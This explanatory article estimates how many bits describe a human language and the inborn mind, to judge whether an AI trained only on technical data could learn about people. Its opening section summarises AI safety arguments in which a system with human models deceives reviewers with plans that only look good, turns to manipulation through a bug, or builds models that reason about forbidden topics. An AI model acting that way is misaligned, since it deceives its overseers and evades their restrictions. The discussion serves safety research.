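# Information-theoretic limits on inferring facts about humanity from technical data

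## What is being asked, and how is information about people measured?

Information-theoretic limits on inferring facts about humanity from technical data are limits on how much any reasoner, however intelligent, could learn about people from material such as source code, physical measurements and mathematics. Information theory measures information in bits and includes theorems about what evidence can reveal. The subject matters mostly because some AI safety proposals would keep an AI system ignorant of people by leaving information about them out of its training data. If engineering designs and physics tables reveal how people think, speak and organise themselves, a strong enough system would learn about people anyway, and the proposals would lose much of their purpose.

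### Training on science alone

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described one such design, called STEM AI after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from those fields, and would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to check that it was not modelling anything outside those problems. Hubinger hoped that a system without detailed models of human behaviour would be far less able to trick people.

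Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, made the underlying argument a year earlier. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and people review the plans. If the AI has a model of what reviewers approve of, it may produce a plan that looks good to them but works badly, so their approval is weak evidence of quality. If it knows only about transit, a plan that looks good probably is good. Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that a system with accurate models of people is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that uses those models to manipulate people, so an ordinary bug might turn the first into the second.

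Hubinger acknowledged several drawbacks of a STEM AI. It would be narrow, although protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring enormous benefits. It could not help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, because its safety depends on never reasoning about people. It might therefore speed up technology and make advanced AI easier to build without making that AI more likely to be aligned. A model that reasons only about permitted topics could also create other models that reason about forbidden ones.

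The main objection concerns oversight and comes from a conversation between Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Trainers can reward a system for its results alone, and results in physics may have little to do with people. But trainers who want to know that the system reached its answer in an acceptable way must also judge its reasoning. Those judgements carry information about the trainers, which the system will pick up, unless there is a standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on humans. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten (a number Shah admitted to making up) and would add perhaps 1% in a system for sales or marketing.

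Garrabrant broadly accepted this. But without such feedback, developers have to rely on something like evolution to find ways of reasoning, which may be alien and hard to inspect. Garrabrant saw two risks of different kinds here and was unsure which was larger. Shah preferred oversight and said they both thought the STEM route was unlikely to work.

Shah was also much more frightened of an arbitrarily smart STEM AI than of one somewhat smarter than people, which seemed comparatively safe. A system with goals may seek resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including the people in it. That system would be making new observations, whereas the limits discussed here apply to a system that reasons only from its training data.

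### Eight languages and a clue

*Technical data* means source code, compiled programs, physical measurements, engineering designs and mathematics. A *contingent fact* is one that depends on history and is not determined by the laws of nature, such as the English word for "water", but not the number of protons in an oxygen atom. An *ideal inferrer* is an imagined reasoner with unlimited computing power that draws every conclusion its evidence and its prior allow. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, is one formal version of an ideal inferrer. Nobody can build an ideal inferrer, but the concept is useful because no real system with the same prior and evidence can reliably work out anything that an ideal inferrer cannot.

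Suppose a programmer's native language is English, Mandarin, Japanese, Hindi, German, French, Russian or Turkish, and the reasoner considers all eight equally likely. A *bit* is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so three bits identify the language by reducing the eight possibilities to four, then two, then one.

*Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to say which of several possibilities is the case. If possibility x has probability p(x), the entropy is

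H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that for equally likely outcomes this reduces to the logarithm of their number, which for eight languages is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the reasoner had given English a probability of one half and split the rest evenly among the other seven, the entropy would be about 2.4 bits. The reasoner would then learn less on average, but learning that the answer was Turkish would provide about 3.8 bits.

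The programmer's software then prints the number 3,14 with a decimal comma. German, French, Russian and Turkish speakers write numbers that way, while speakers of the other four languages use a point, so four candidates and two bits of uncertainty remain. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Real programmers don't always follow their language's convention. If one in ten in each group uses the other convention, the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits.

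More output from the same programmer would make the clue more reliable, but even a thousand printed numbers together carry at most one bit about the language, because the decimal sign does not distinguish German from Turkish. Further analysis cannot add to this, since a theorem called the data processing inequality shows that no computation on a clue can raise its mutual information with anything else. How much a data set reveals about people therefore depends much less on its size than on how many different distinctions among people affect its contents.

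Entropy presupposes a set of possibilities with probabilities attached. Grünwald and Vitányi recount that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought this reasonable for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubtful for a novel. It seems doubtful for human history too. Kolmogorov's alternative measures the information in a single object. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given y as input. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity, and so do the first ten thousand digits of π, because short programs can print them. A string of coin tosses almost always has complexity close to its own length.

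Let x be a file containing a full dictionary and grammar of Turkish. Three bits were enough to pick Turkish from the list, but they don't contain any Turkish words, whereas K(x) includes the bits needed to produce all the words in the file. If y is a file with the dictionaries and grammars of all eight languages, K(x|y) is about three bits plus a small constant, since the program only needs the number of the entry to copy. If y is the printout with the decimal comma, K(x|y) is almost as large as K(x).

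Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, state a theorem that connects the two measures. When a computable probability distribution P generates the objects, their average Kolmogorov complexity is at least the entropy of P and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. In the example, the entropy is three bits, and K(P) includes the bits needed to specify the contents of eight dictionaries. Anyone who argues that a few bits are enough to identify a human language is therefore assuming that the reasoner already has the list or can generate it.

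The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant that does not grow with x, so it is nearly meaningless for a short label like "Turkish" but fairly robust for a long dictionary. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice researchers estimate it by the size of the output from a compression program such as gzip, which may be well above the true value.

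### Containing, decoding and computing

Three different questions hide in the phrase "could technical data reveal humanity?", and an answer to one does not settle the others.

*Do the data contain information about people?* They almost certainly do, if any mutual information above zero counts. Kumar and Garrabrant observed that even seemingly independent tasks reveal a little about the human motives behind them, and that abstract puzzles hold information about whoever designed them. But half a bit about a decimal sign would also meet that standard, so it is more useful to ask how many bits the data contain, and about which facts.

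*Could a reasoner decode that information without reference data?* Reference data are separate, already labelled information that lets a reasoner interpret a pattern. In the calculation above, the comma was worth one bit because the reasoner knew which languages use it. A reasoner who knew only the names of the eight languages would still give each a probability of one in eight after seeing the comma, so the mutual information would be zero. A table of number conventions would restore the bit. By comparing many programs, the reasoner could notice that programmers fall into two groups, but could not tell which group speaks Turkish. Code stylometry, the identification of programmers from habits visible in their code, has the same problem without labelled samples.

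Mutual information depends on a joint probability distribution, which specifies how likely each combination of clue and hidden fact is. This distribution usually comes from a well-informed human observer when the question is whether data contain information about people, but it has to come from the reasoner's own prior when the question is about decoding.

Ancient scripts illustrate the problem. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Crete and Greece, in 1952, building on Alice Kober's analysis of where signs occur and how they change. The language was Greek, which scholars could already read. The older Cretan script Linear A shares 60 syllable signs with Linear B, so specialists can guess at many of its sounds, but they have not agreed on what the words mean. Linear A has fewer inscriptions than Linear B, and many are inventories.

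This may be changing. In June, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing a claimed decipherment by Tom Di Mino, a self-taught engineer and an acquaintance of the blog's author. Di Mino reads the script as an extinct Semitic language, so his solution too relies on known languages. In December, National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) described a dispute among researchers over a new AI-assisted reading of the Indus civilisation's script. None of this proves much about an ideal inferrer, which might succeed where scholars have failed. But the scholars began with an enormous advantage over a STEM AI, because they knew what people are like and what they tend to write down.

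Goldwasser, Kalai and Gruber (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, studied translation when no parallel texts exist and the two bodies of text may cover different subjects. For two simplified models of language, they proved bounds on how much data a translator needs and checked them on synthetic data. In these models, error rates fall as the language grows more complex and as the two sides have more common ground. Translation can therefore be possible without a dictionary, because shared subject matter can partly substitute for one. A system trained on physics shares that subject with people, which would presumably help it more with technical writing than with personal letters.

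*Could a reasoner do the decoding with realistic computing power?* Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. Suppose the programmer adds random padding to the name of the language, encrypts the result with a public key, and publishes both the key and the ciphertext. The key and ciphertext together determine the language, so an ideal inferrer gets all three bits, while a reasoner that cannot break the encryption gets practically none.

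To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reasoner can run. The information in a clue is how much it improves the best average prediction any member of V can make. When V includes every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. When V is limited, the data processing inequality fails. For example, decrypting a message raises the usable information from about zero to a substantial amount.

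Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take this further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They argue that the same object can look random or structured depending on the observer's computing resources, and they propose epiplexity as a measure of the structure that a limited observer can extract. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games from the rules alone, without any human games. The rules and the training algorithm are short, so both classical theories imply that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, which Finzi and colleagues reasonably find absurd.

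Everything AlphaZero discovered about good play followed from the rules and its training procedure, but contingent facts about people, by definition, do not follow from the laws of nature. A reasoner that computes from those laws alone can at best work out the range of histories they permit, with some probability for each. Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging the family of predictors never increases the uncertainty that remains after a clue. An ideal inferrer's remaining uncertainty is thus a lower bound for every weaker reasoner that faces the same distribution. If technical data lack the bits to single out a human language, no amount of computing can supply them, though a real system may also fail to extract bits that are there.

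## How many bits describe a human language?

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, calculate that an average adult English speaker stores about 12.5 million bits about the language. This is a Fermi estimate, which uses rough assumptions to get within a small factor of the right answer, and they trust the order of magnitude more than the exact digits.

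For each part of the language, they compared a learner's uncertainty before hearing any English with an adult speaker's uncertainty afterwards. The difference, in bits, is what the learner has acquired. The imagined learner starts with few biases and treats a wide range of possibilities as about equally likely. Mollica and Piantadosi give three values for each part, in bits:

| Part of the language | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
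|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Word meanings make up 96% of the best guess, and they are also where the calculation is weakest.

### Sounds, word forms, frequencies and syntax

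A phoneme is a sound that distinguishes one word from another, like the *p* and *b* in "pat" and "bat". Those two differ mainly in voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that a learner begins with a possible range of 400 milliseconds. An adult's knowledge of sounds like *p* amounts to about three bits, which is like halving that range three times, to 50 milliseconds. After similar calculations for other acoustic cues, they allowed 15 bits per phoneme and 50 phonemes, for a total of 750 bits.

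Specifying an English word form, the sequence of phonemes in a word, takes 43 bits on average if you know only how common each phoneme is. English words follow patterns (none begins with the sound *ng*, for example), so a model that predicts each phoneme from the three before it needs only 16 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi guessed that the true figure was about 10 bits and multiplied it by a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms to get 400,000 bits.

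To estimate how much people know about word frequencies, they asked 251 people online which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of the answers were right. They reasoned that people sort words into M classes, from rare to common, and go wrong only when both words fall in the same class, which happens with probability 1/M. An error rate of 23.4% then implies about four classes, or two bits per word. But a person who can't tell two words apart will still guess right half the time, so the error rate should be 1/(2M), which implies about two classes, or one bit per word. This reduces the total from 80,000 bits to about 40,000, which is their lower bound.

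The syntax estimate is easy to redo by hand. To understand "Jill's sister cried", a listener has to know that "Jill's" goes with "sister" and not that "sister" goes with "cried". There are two ways to group three words in pairs, so the right grouping is worth one bit. Four words allow five groupings, or 2.3 bits. In general, a sentence of *l* words has C(*l* − 1) possible groupings, where C(n) is the Catalan number

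C(n) = (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!).

An eleven-word sentence has C(10) = 16,796 possible binary parse trees, so specifying one takes about 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the main constructions of English. The total was 697 bits, just over six per sentence. They doubled the number of sentences to get the upper bound and halved the sentence lengths to get the lower one.

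This method counts only how words group together, so it leaves out, for instance, verb endings and which word orders are ungrammatical in English. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, syntax would still take far fewer bits than vocabulary.

### The meanings of 40,000 words

The lower bound for word meanings assumes that the learner already has 40,000 concepts and only needs to find out which word goes with which. Three words and three concepts can be matched in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the right matching is worth 2.6 bits. For 40,000 words the number of matchings is 40,000!, and Stirling's approximation gives its logarithm:

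log₂ n! ≈ n (log₂ n − 1.4427) + ½ log₂ (2πn).

With n = 40,000, the first term is about 553,800 and the second is 9, which matches the figure in the table. This is about 14 bits per word.

The best guess instead treats every possible meaning as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where each word covers a small region. Someone who learns "accordion" can rule out nearly all of the space, though they may remain unsure whether a concertina counts. If learning shrinks the uncertainty from a spread of R to a spread of r, the ratio R/r determines the number of bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated this ratio from distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. They took R from words far apart and r from close neighbours, and got between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. The best guess assumes one bit in each of 300 dimensions, which gives 300 bits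 per word and 12 million for the whole vocabulary. The upper bound assumes two bits in each of 500 dimensions.

This calculation contains a mistake. The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ contains the term ½ log₂ σ², which equals log₂ σ, so shrinking the spread from R to r yields log₂ (R/r) bits per dimension. Mollica and Piantadosi dropped the square in their formula for many dimensions and got half of that. With the square restored, their data and assumptions give about 24 million bits for word meanings and an upper bound of 80 million. This raises the estimate from 1.5 megabytes to three.

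The assumptions behind the estimates matter more than the slip. The blog post *How much information is in a language?* praises the attempt but rejects both methods. The first assumes that the learner matches each word to a concept they already have. That may well be true of water, red or hot, but the post argues that many other meanings would not exist without language. The second describes meanings using dimensions, such as one that separates female from male and another that separates adult from child. The learner must already know what these dimensions are, but the estimate includes no bits for them. The post also doubts that everything people can express fits into such a simple space.

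Research on models of this kind partly supports the last doubt. The 300 dimensions come from an early program that derived word meanings from which words occur together in texts. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) surveyed its successors, up to large language models, and concluded that they account for much of word meaning and related human behaviour but still miss certain semantic phenomena.

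If the concepts are not ready-made, the lower bound leaves out the bits needed to build them. If the space is too simple, the best guess could be too low or too high. Some meanings may need far more than 300 bits, the size of about 37 characters of uncompressed text. But the method also treats every word and dimension as independent. Anyone who knows "teach" can largely predict "teacher", so a description that used such regularities would be shorter.

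Another way to represent meaning is as a network of linked concepts. *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (2013) estimates about 10 bits per link for a small network, including four bits for the link's strength. At that rate, 300 bits per word would encode 30 links. In a network of 40,000 words, each link needs more bits because it has more possible endpoints, so 300 bits would encode fewer than 20. That seems too few for a word like "accordion", let alone "justice", though nobody knows how many links would be enough.

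Vocabulary size also matters, because almost all of the total scales with it. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) takes 60,000 words as typical, which would raise the uncorrected best guess to about 18.7 million bits. The same paper estimates that a child hears between 32 million and 142 million words by age 18. To learn 12.5 million bits from them, a child would need to extract an average of between 0.09 and 0.4 bits from each word heard.

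### What an outsider would have to add

The estimate measures what a learner adds to the human mind and experience they already have. Let x be a full description of an adult's English and y a full description of the mind and experience that the adult brought to learning it. The 12.5 million bits are then more like an estimate of K(x|y) than of K(x). Having y as extra input never lengthens the shortest program for x by more than a small constant, so K(x) is at least about as large as K(x|y), and it may be much larger.

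Mollica and Piantadosi assume a good deal of y. Their learner already knows the limits of human hearing, which acoustic cues to listen for and which dimensions meanings vary along. If explaining each of the 300 dimensions to an outsider took 5,000 characters of text, at eight bits per character, the explanations would total 12 million bits, as much as the entire best guess for word meanings. They would also have to be in a language the outsider could already read.

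Experience is also part of y. An outsider could work out from English sentence patterns that "laugh" names something one participant does alone, but that wouldn't tell them what laughing is. Mollica and Piantadosi cite an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that a person's memory holds on the order of a billion bits, about 80 times their figure for language. Understanding English surely doesn't require all of one person's memories, but it does draw on the kinds of things people remember. The inborn part of y is separate, and researchers have tried to bound it from the size of the genome.

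Mollica and Piantadosi also list some knowledge of language itself that they left out, including the predictability of word sequences, how sentences connect in a conversation, intonation, and the accents and habits of individual speakers. They leave out pragmatics, the use of context to convey more than the words literally mean, because nobody has defined the space of possibilities well enough to count bits in it. Pragmatics might be among the most useful parts of language for anyone who wanted to persuade or deceive people.

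However, an outsider would start with some relevant knowledge. A system with knowledge of physics presumably has some concept of water and heat, even if it has never seen the words for them.

### How much grammar languages share

If all human languages had nearly the same structure, and general principles explained that structure, an outsider might derive much of it without seeing any language. Researchers can check how similar languages are using Grambank, a database that covers 2,430 languages. It records 195 grammatical features, such as whether a language marks tense on its verbs and whether the verb comes last in a sentence.

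*Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the database, analysed the 113 yes-or-no features with the fewest gaps in the data, across 1,509 languages. If every combination of answers were possible, there would be 2¹¹³ grammars, more than 10³⁴, and specifying one would take 113 bits. Nearly every language in the sample had its own combination.

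The real number of bits is lower, for two reasons. First, many features have the same value in most languages, which makes them predictable. Two languages in the sample differ on 39 of the 113 features on average, but they would differ on about 56 if every feature split the languages evenly. A feature on which two random languages disagree 35% of the time is like a coin that lands heads 22% of the time, and one toss of that coin carries 0.76 bits. The 113 features therefore carry at most about 86 bits, or slightly more after allowing for gaps in the data.

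Features are also correlated. Japanese puts the object before the verb and uses postpositions, so "from Tokyo" becomes "Tokyo from", while English does the reverse in both cases. If half of all languages put the object before the verb, and 90% of languages pair the two features as Japanese or English does, the features together would carry about 1.5 bits instead of 2, because the first usually predicts the second.

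Skirgård and colleagues measured this overlap using principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with a smaller number of combined dimensions. They found that the best number of dimensions was 19, which together accounted for 49% of the variation. These figures don't convert directly into bits, but they imply that a few settings can't determine a whole grammar and that grammatical features don't all vary independently.

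Much of the overlap comes from common ancestry. Skirgård and colleagues found that family relationships explained 72% of the variation in an average feature, compared with 3% for geographical location, though the two are hard to separate because languages spread across territory as they split. A reasoner who knew Spanish could therefore guess much of Portuguese grammar. This is little help to a reasoner who knows no human language and so needs patterns that arise independently of ancestry.

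Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals, all of the form "if a language has X, it tends to have Y". A simple test for correlation supported 174 of them. But related languages can inherit the same pair of features from a common ancestor, so they don't count as independent evidence. When Verkerk and colleagues controlled for descent and location, only 89 universals still had support. Of these, 60 also passed a test of whether the two features had tended to change together as languages evolved.

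The share of universals that held up varied by type. Of 30 about hierarchies, 24 held up, including the one that says a language with a special form for exactly two things also has a plural. Of 65 that linked one word order to another, 24 held up, including the link between object-first order and postpositions. Only 8 of 72 that connected word order with other parts of grammar held up, as did 4 of 24 that fitted none of these types.

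A universal without exceptions rules out one of the four combinations of two yes-or-no features. If the other three are equally likely, it saves 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.4 bits, so sixty universals would save only about 25 bits. Exceptions and overlaps would lower this total, and many of the surviving universals do overlap because they involve the same feature, the order of adposition and noun. Correlations that run in both directions, as in the example of Japanese and English, would raise it. Either way, tens of bits of grammar probably remain undetermined.

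Whether an outsider could work out the universals in advance depends on what causes them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology treats recurring patterns as evidence of how people process and learn language, such as a preference for keeping related words close together. An outsider who knew nothing about people might derive a pattern caused by a pressure on any efficient code, but would need to know about human memory to derive one caused by a quirk of that memory. Verkerk and colleagues say their analyses cannot distinguish between the possible causes.

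Comparisons between languages also leave out whatever all languages share. A feature that never varies has zero entropy for a linguist who takes human language as given, but an outsider might have to learn it. The figure of 86 bits is for a reasoner who already has the questionnaire and understands the questions, just as the figure of three bits for Turkish was for one who already had a list of languages.

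Knowing the universals of grammar would still reveal almost nothing about a language's vocabulary. Nothing about efficient communication or human memory requires English speakers to call water "water". At ten bits each, the forms of 70 words carry as much information as Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for all of English syntax.

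## How many bits describe the inborn human mind?

Mollica and Piantadosi's imagined learner already has a human mind when it starts learning English. An outsider would also need a description of the inborn part of that mind. People inherit this part mainly through their DNA, which can hold about 6.2 billion bits, though probably far fewer matter for psychology.

### From the whole genome to the working part

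DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, so each position takes at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits to specify. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, which biologists call base pairs. The ceiling is therefore

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits,

or 775 megabytes. Each person has two copies, one from each parent, but these are so similar that the second adds little to a description of the species.

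Much of this sequence seems to be more or less random filler. To find the parts that matter, biologists look for purifying selection, the tendency of harmful changes to die out. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) compared pairs of mammal genomes to find stretches that selection had protected from insertions and deletions. Their estimate, 8.2% of the genome, comes to about 508 million bits, or 64 megabytes.

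Other methods give different shares. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compared 240 mammals and found significant constraint on only 3.5% of the genome. Such comparisons miss DNA that matters in humans but not in most other mammals, and Rands and colleagues found that such DNA is common outside genes. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by studying variation among living people. They inferred that mutations are harmful, though mostly only slightly, in about 7–9% of the DNA that does not code for proteins.

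The ENCODE project, which mapped biochemical activity across the genome, classed 80% of it as functional. But it counted any stretch that cells copy into RNA or that certain proteins attach to, even if this has no effect on the organism. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* puts the range from evolutionary studies at 3–15%, or 186 million to 930 million bits.

These figures allow two bits for every functional position, which is often too many. Three letters of a gene can hold six bits, but they specify one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes at most log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits. But positions that look unimportant one at a time may matter together. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 positions. Selection barely affected any single position, and each held only 0.088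 bits on average, but together the positions held 88 bits.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) raises a more basic objection to counting positions. Suppose a random genome of five million letters evolves one letter at a time until no single change would improve it. If each letter affects survival independently, evolution finds the best letter at every position. But if the effect of every letter depends on all the others, evolution stops after about 17 improvements. Any further change would do harm, so counting protected positions would attribute ten million bits to selection, even though nearly every letter is left over from the random start.

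Peck and Waxman conclude that such counts are an unreliable measure of what natural selection has created. But an outsider who wanted to reconstruct the genome would still need the leftover letters and could not work them out from the environment, so the count is a better measure of what an outsider lacks than of what selection has achieved.

### The differences from chimpanzees

A reasoner that already had the chimpanzee genome would need only the differences between it and the human genome. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) published nearly gapless genomes of six ape species, including the repetitive regions that earlier versions left out. They found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome does not match one-to-one with that of another species. These mismatches affect 5 to 15 times as much DNA as single-letter changes do, though part of that disparity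 reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA.

*Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of mutations separating humans and chimpanzees in the tens of millions. Suppose there are 30 million single-letter changes, or about one in every 103 positions. Listing them efficiently takes about 8.1 bits per change for the position and 1.6 bits for which of the three other letters is there, or about 290 million bits in total. Writing out another 12.5% of the genome in full would add 775 million bits. Much of that 12.5% is repeats and duplicated segments, though, and a program can produce a duplicate by copying the original.

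Luo and colleagues think that only a small fraction of the mutations contribute much to distinctively human traits. If 8.2% of the 30 million changes were in functional DNA, listing those would take about 24 million bits. The real number is probably lower, because selection tends to remove changes in functional DNA.

They also looked for the regions that changed fastest after the human and chimpanzee lines split, which Yoo and colleagues date to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. They found 1,596, covering 1.7 million positions, or 0.05% of the genome, which would take 3.4 million bits to write out in full. Some of these regions can boost gene activity in the developing brain, but some do so in heart cells. *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* compared an earlier list of 1,581 such regions with the DNA that regulates genes in the cerebellum and found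 that only 11% overlapped.

Given a complete description of a chimpanzee, the distinctively human part of the inborn mind may take only a few million more bits to describe. In the notation used for languages, this is an estimate of K(x|y), where y is the chimpanzee description. A system trained on physics has no y, so it would also need the bits for everything people share with other apes, which presumably includes hunger, fear and attachment to their young.

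### Why the genome cannot list every connection

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that it takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹) to specify which neuron a connection leads to. A list of all 10¹⁴ connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

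The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair needs 302², or about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. For larger brains, the genome must instead contain rules for growing connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Zador suspects that much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats one basic circuit with small variations, which would save many bits.

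Rules can still produce specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by mothers of the other species still grow up to dig like their biological parents. Other inborn abilities provide a framework that experience fills in. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight. But each individual has to learn which faces belong to whom. Zador suggests that language may work similarly, with inborn circuits that help children learn whichever vocabulary and syntax they hear.

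The genome limits only the inborn part of the information in a brain. An adult brain may contain far more information than the genome, because much of its wiring depends on experience.

### Squeezing a neural network through a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested how much ability can survive this kind of compression. They used artificial neural networks, in which numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. A large network represented the brain, and a much smaller one the genome.

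Each neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits. The small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the weight of the connection between them. Shuvaev and colleagues built the large network by running the small one on every pair of neurons. They then trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the improved weights, and used it to build the next large network. For the simplest task, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

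What mattered was how well the large network performed straight after it was built, before any further training:

| Task | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights of a digit network, its score fell to that level, so the small network had captured which weight each connection should have, not just the overall mix of weights. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, the main result used 4.9-fold compression, though further compression reduced initial performance only modestly.

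The compressed networks started out better but did not learn faster. How well their abilities carried over to new tasks depended on the task. Compressed initial weights from training on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Those from training on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the weights directly, with 92 times fewer parameters. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first two layers, which process an image first, the compressed version did better than direct copying. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

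A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), studied networks that gain new modules as they learn more tasks. When these networks were trained directly, the weights in the newest modules were harder to compress than those in older ones, but weights generated through a bottleneck were about equally compressible in all modules.

The "genome" of the most compressed digit network had 613 parameters, which take about 20,000 bits at 32 bits each, compared with about 20 million bits for the full network's 636,010 parameters. Counting the connections in a brain may therefore greatly overstate how many bits its inborn abilities require.

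The experiments are still far from biology. The brain would need roughly 600,000-fold compression, and recognizing digits is much simpler than reading another person's intentions. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method suits large networks because the labels' length grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Short labels are therefore enough to distinguish the neurons, but this doesn't guarantee that a small genome can specify the right connections for a given ability. Their procedure also feeds what each network learns back into the genome, which natural evolution does not do.

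### Could the true figure be higher or lower?

A genome has no effect without a cell to express it. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that genomic "encoding" is a metaphor, because a gene produces its usual protein only under the right conditions, and factors outside the genome can change the course of development. A full description of the inborn mind must therefore cover the fertilised egg and the conditions in which a child develops.

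Some of this would add few bits. The table that translates three-letter groups into amino acids has 64 entries with 21 possible values each, so it takes at most 64 × 4.4, or about 281 bits. Many of the egg's other parts are proteins that the mother's genome already specifies, though a description would still have to include which are present and where. The laws of physics and chemistry also belong in the description, but a system trained on technical data would already have them. The bits for the womb and for normal care after birth are much harder to count. Together, these additions seem unlikely to exceed the billions of bits in the full genome, but they could be substantial compared with its functional part.

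Most of the functional part may have little to do with psychology, because it also has to build the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) estimates the brain's share from how fast selection can add information to an organism's traits. If half a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. Worden argues that the long-term gain across all traits is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per pair. With four offspring, this is one bit. If the brain received a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, its design would contain at most 10 million bits, close to the estimate for an adult's English.

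The tenth is only an illustration, and the speed limit is controversial. The physicist David MacKay had calculated that a sexually reproducing species with a genome of G bits could gain about √G bits per generation. Worden objects that MacKay's model adds up the benefits of separate genes, whereas a complex organ may fail if one part is wrong. But Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound that doesn't require benefits to add up and also allows much faster gains than Worden's. They explain that the older limits were so strict because they left out chance, and that weak selection in a large population can add far more information for the same loss in survival and reproduction.

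In their example, a population of 10,000 could gain up to 600 bits per generation, though they doubt that humans ever sustained that rate for long. About 240,000 generations have passed since the split from chimpanzees, if each lasted 25 years. Worden's one bit per generation would allow 240,000 bits of new design in that time, while 600 bits would allow 144 million. Worden's 10 million bits is therefore a plausible guess about the brain but not a safe upper limit. For inborn psychology as a whole, 10 million to a few hundred million bits seems reasonable. The top of that range applies if much of the functional genome affects the brain.

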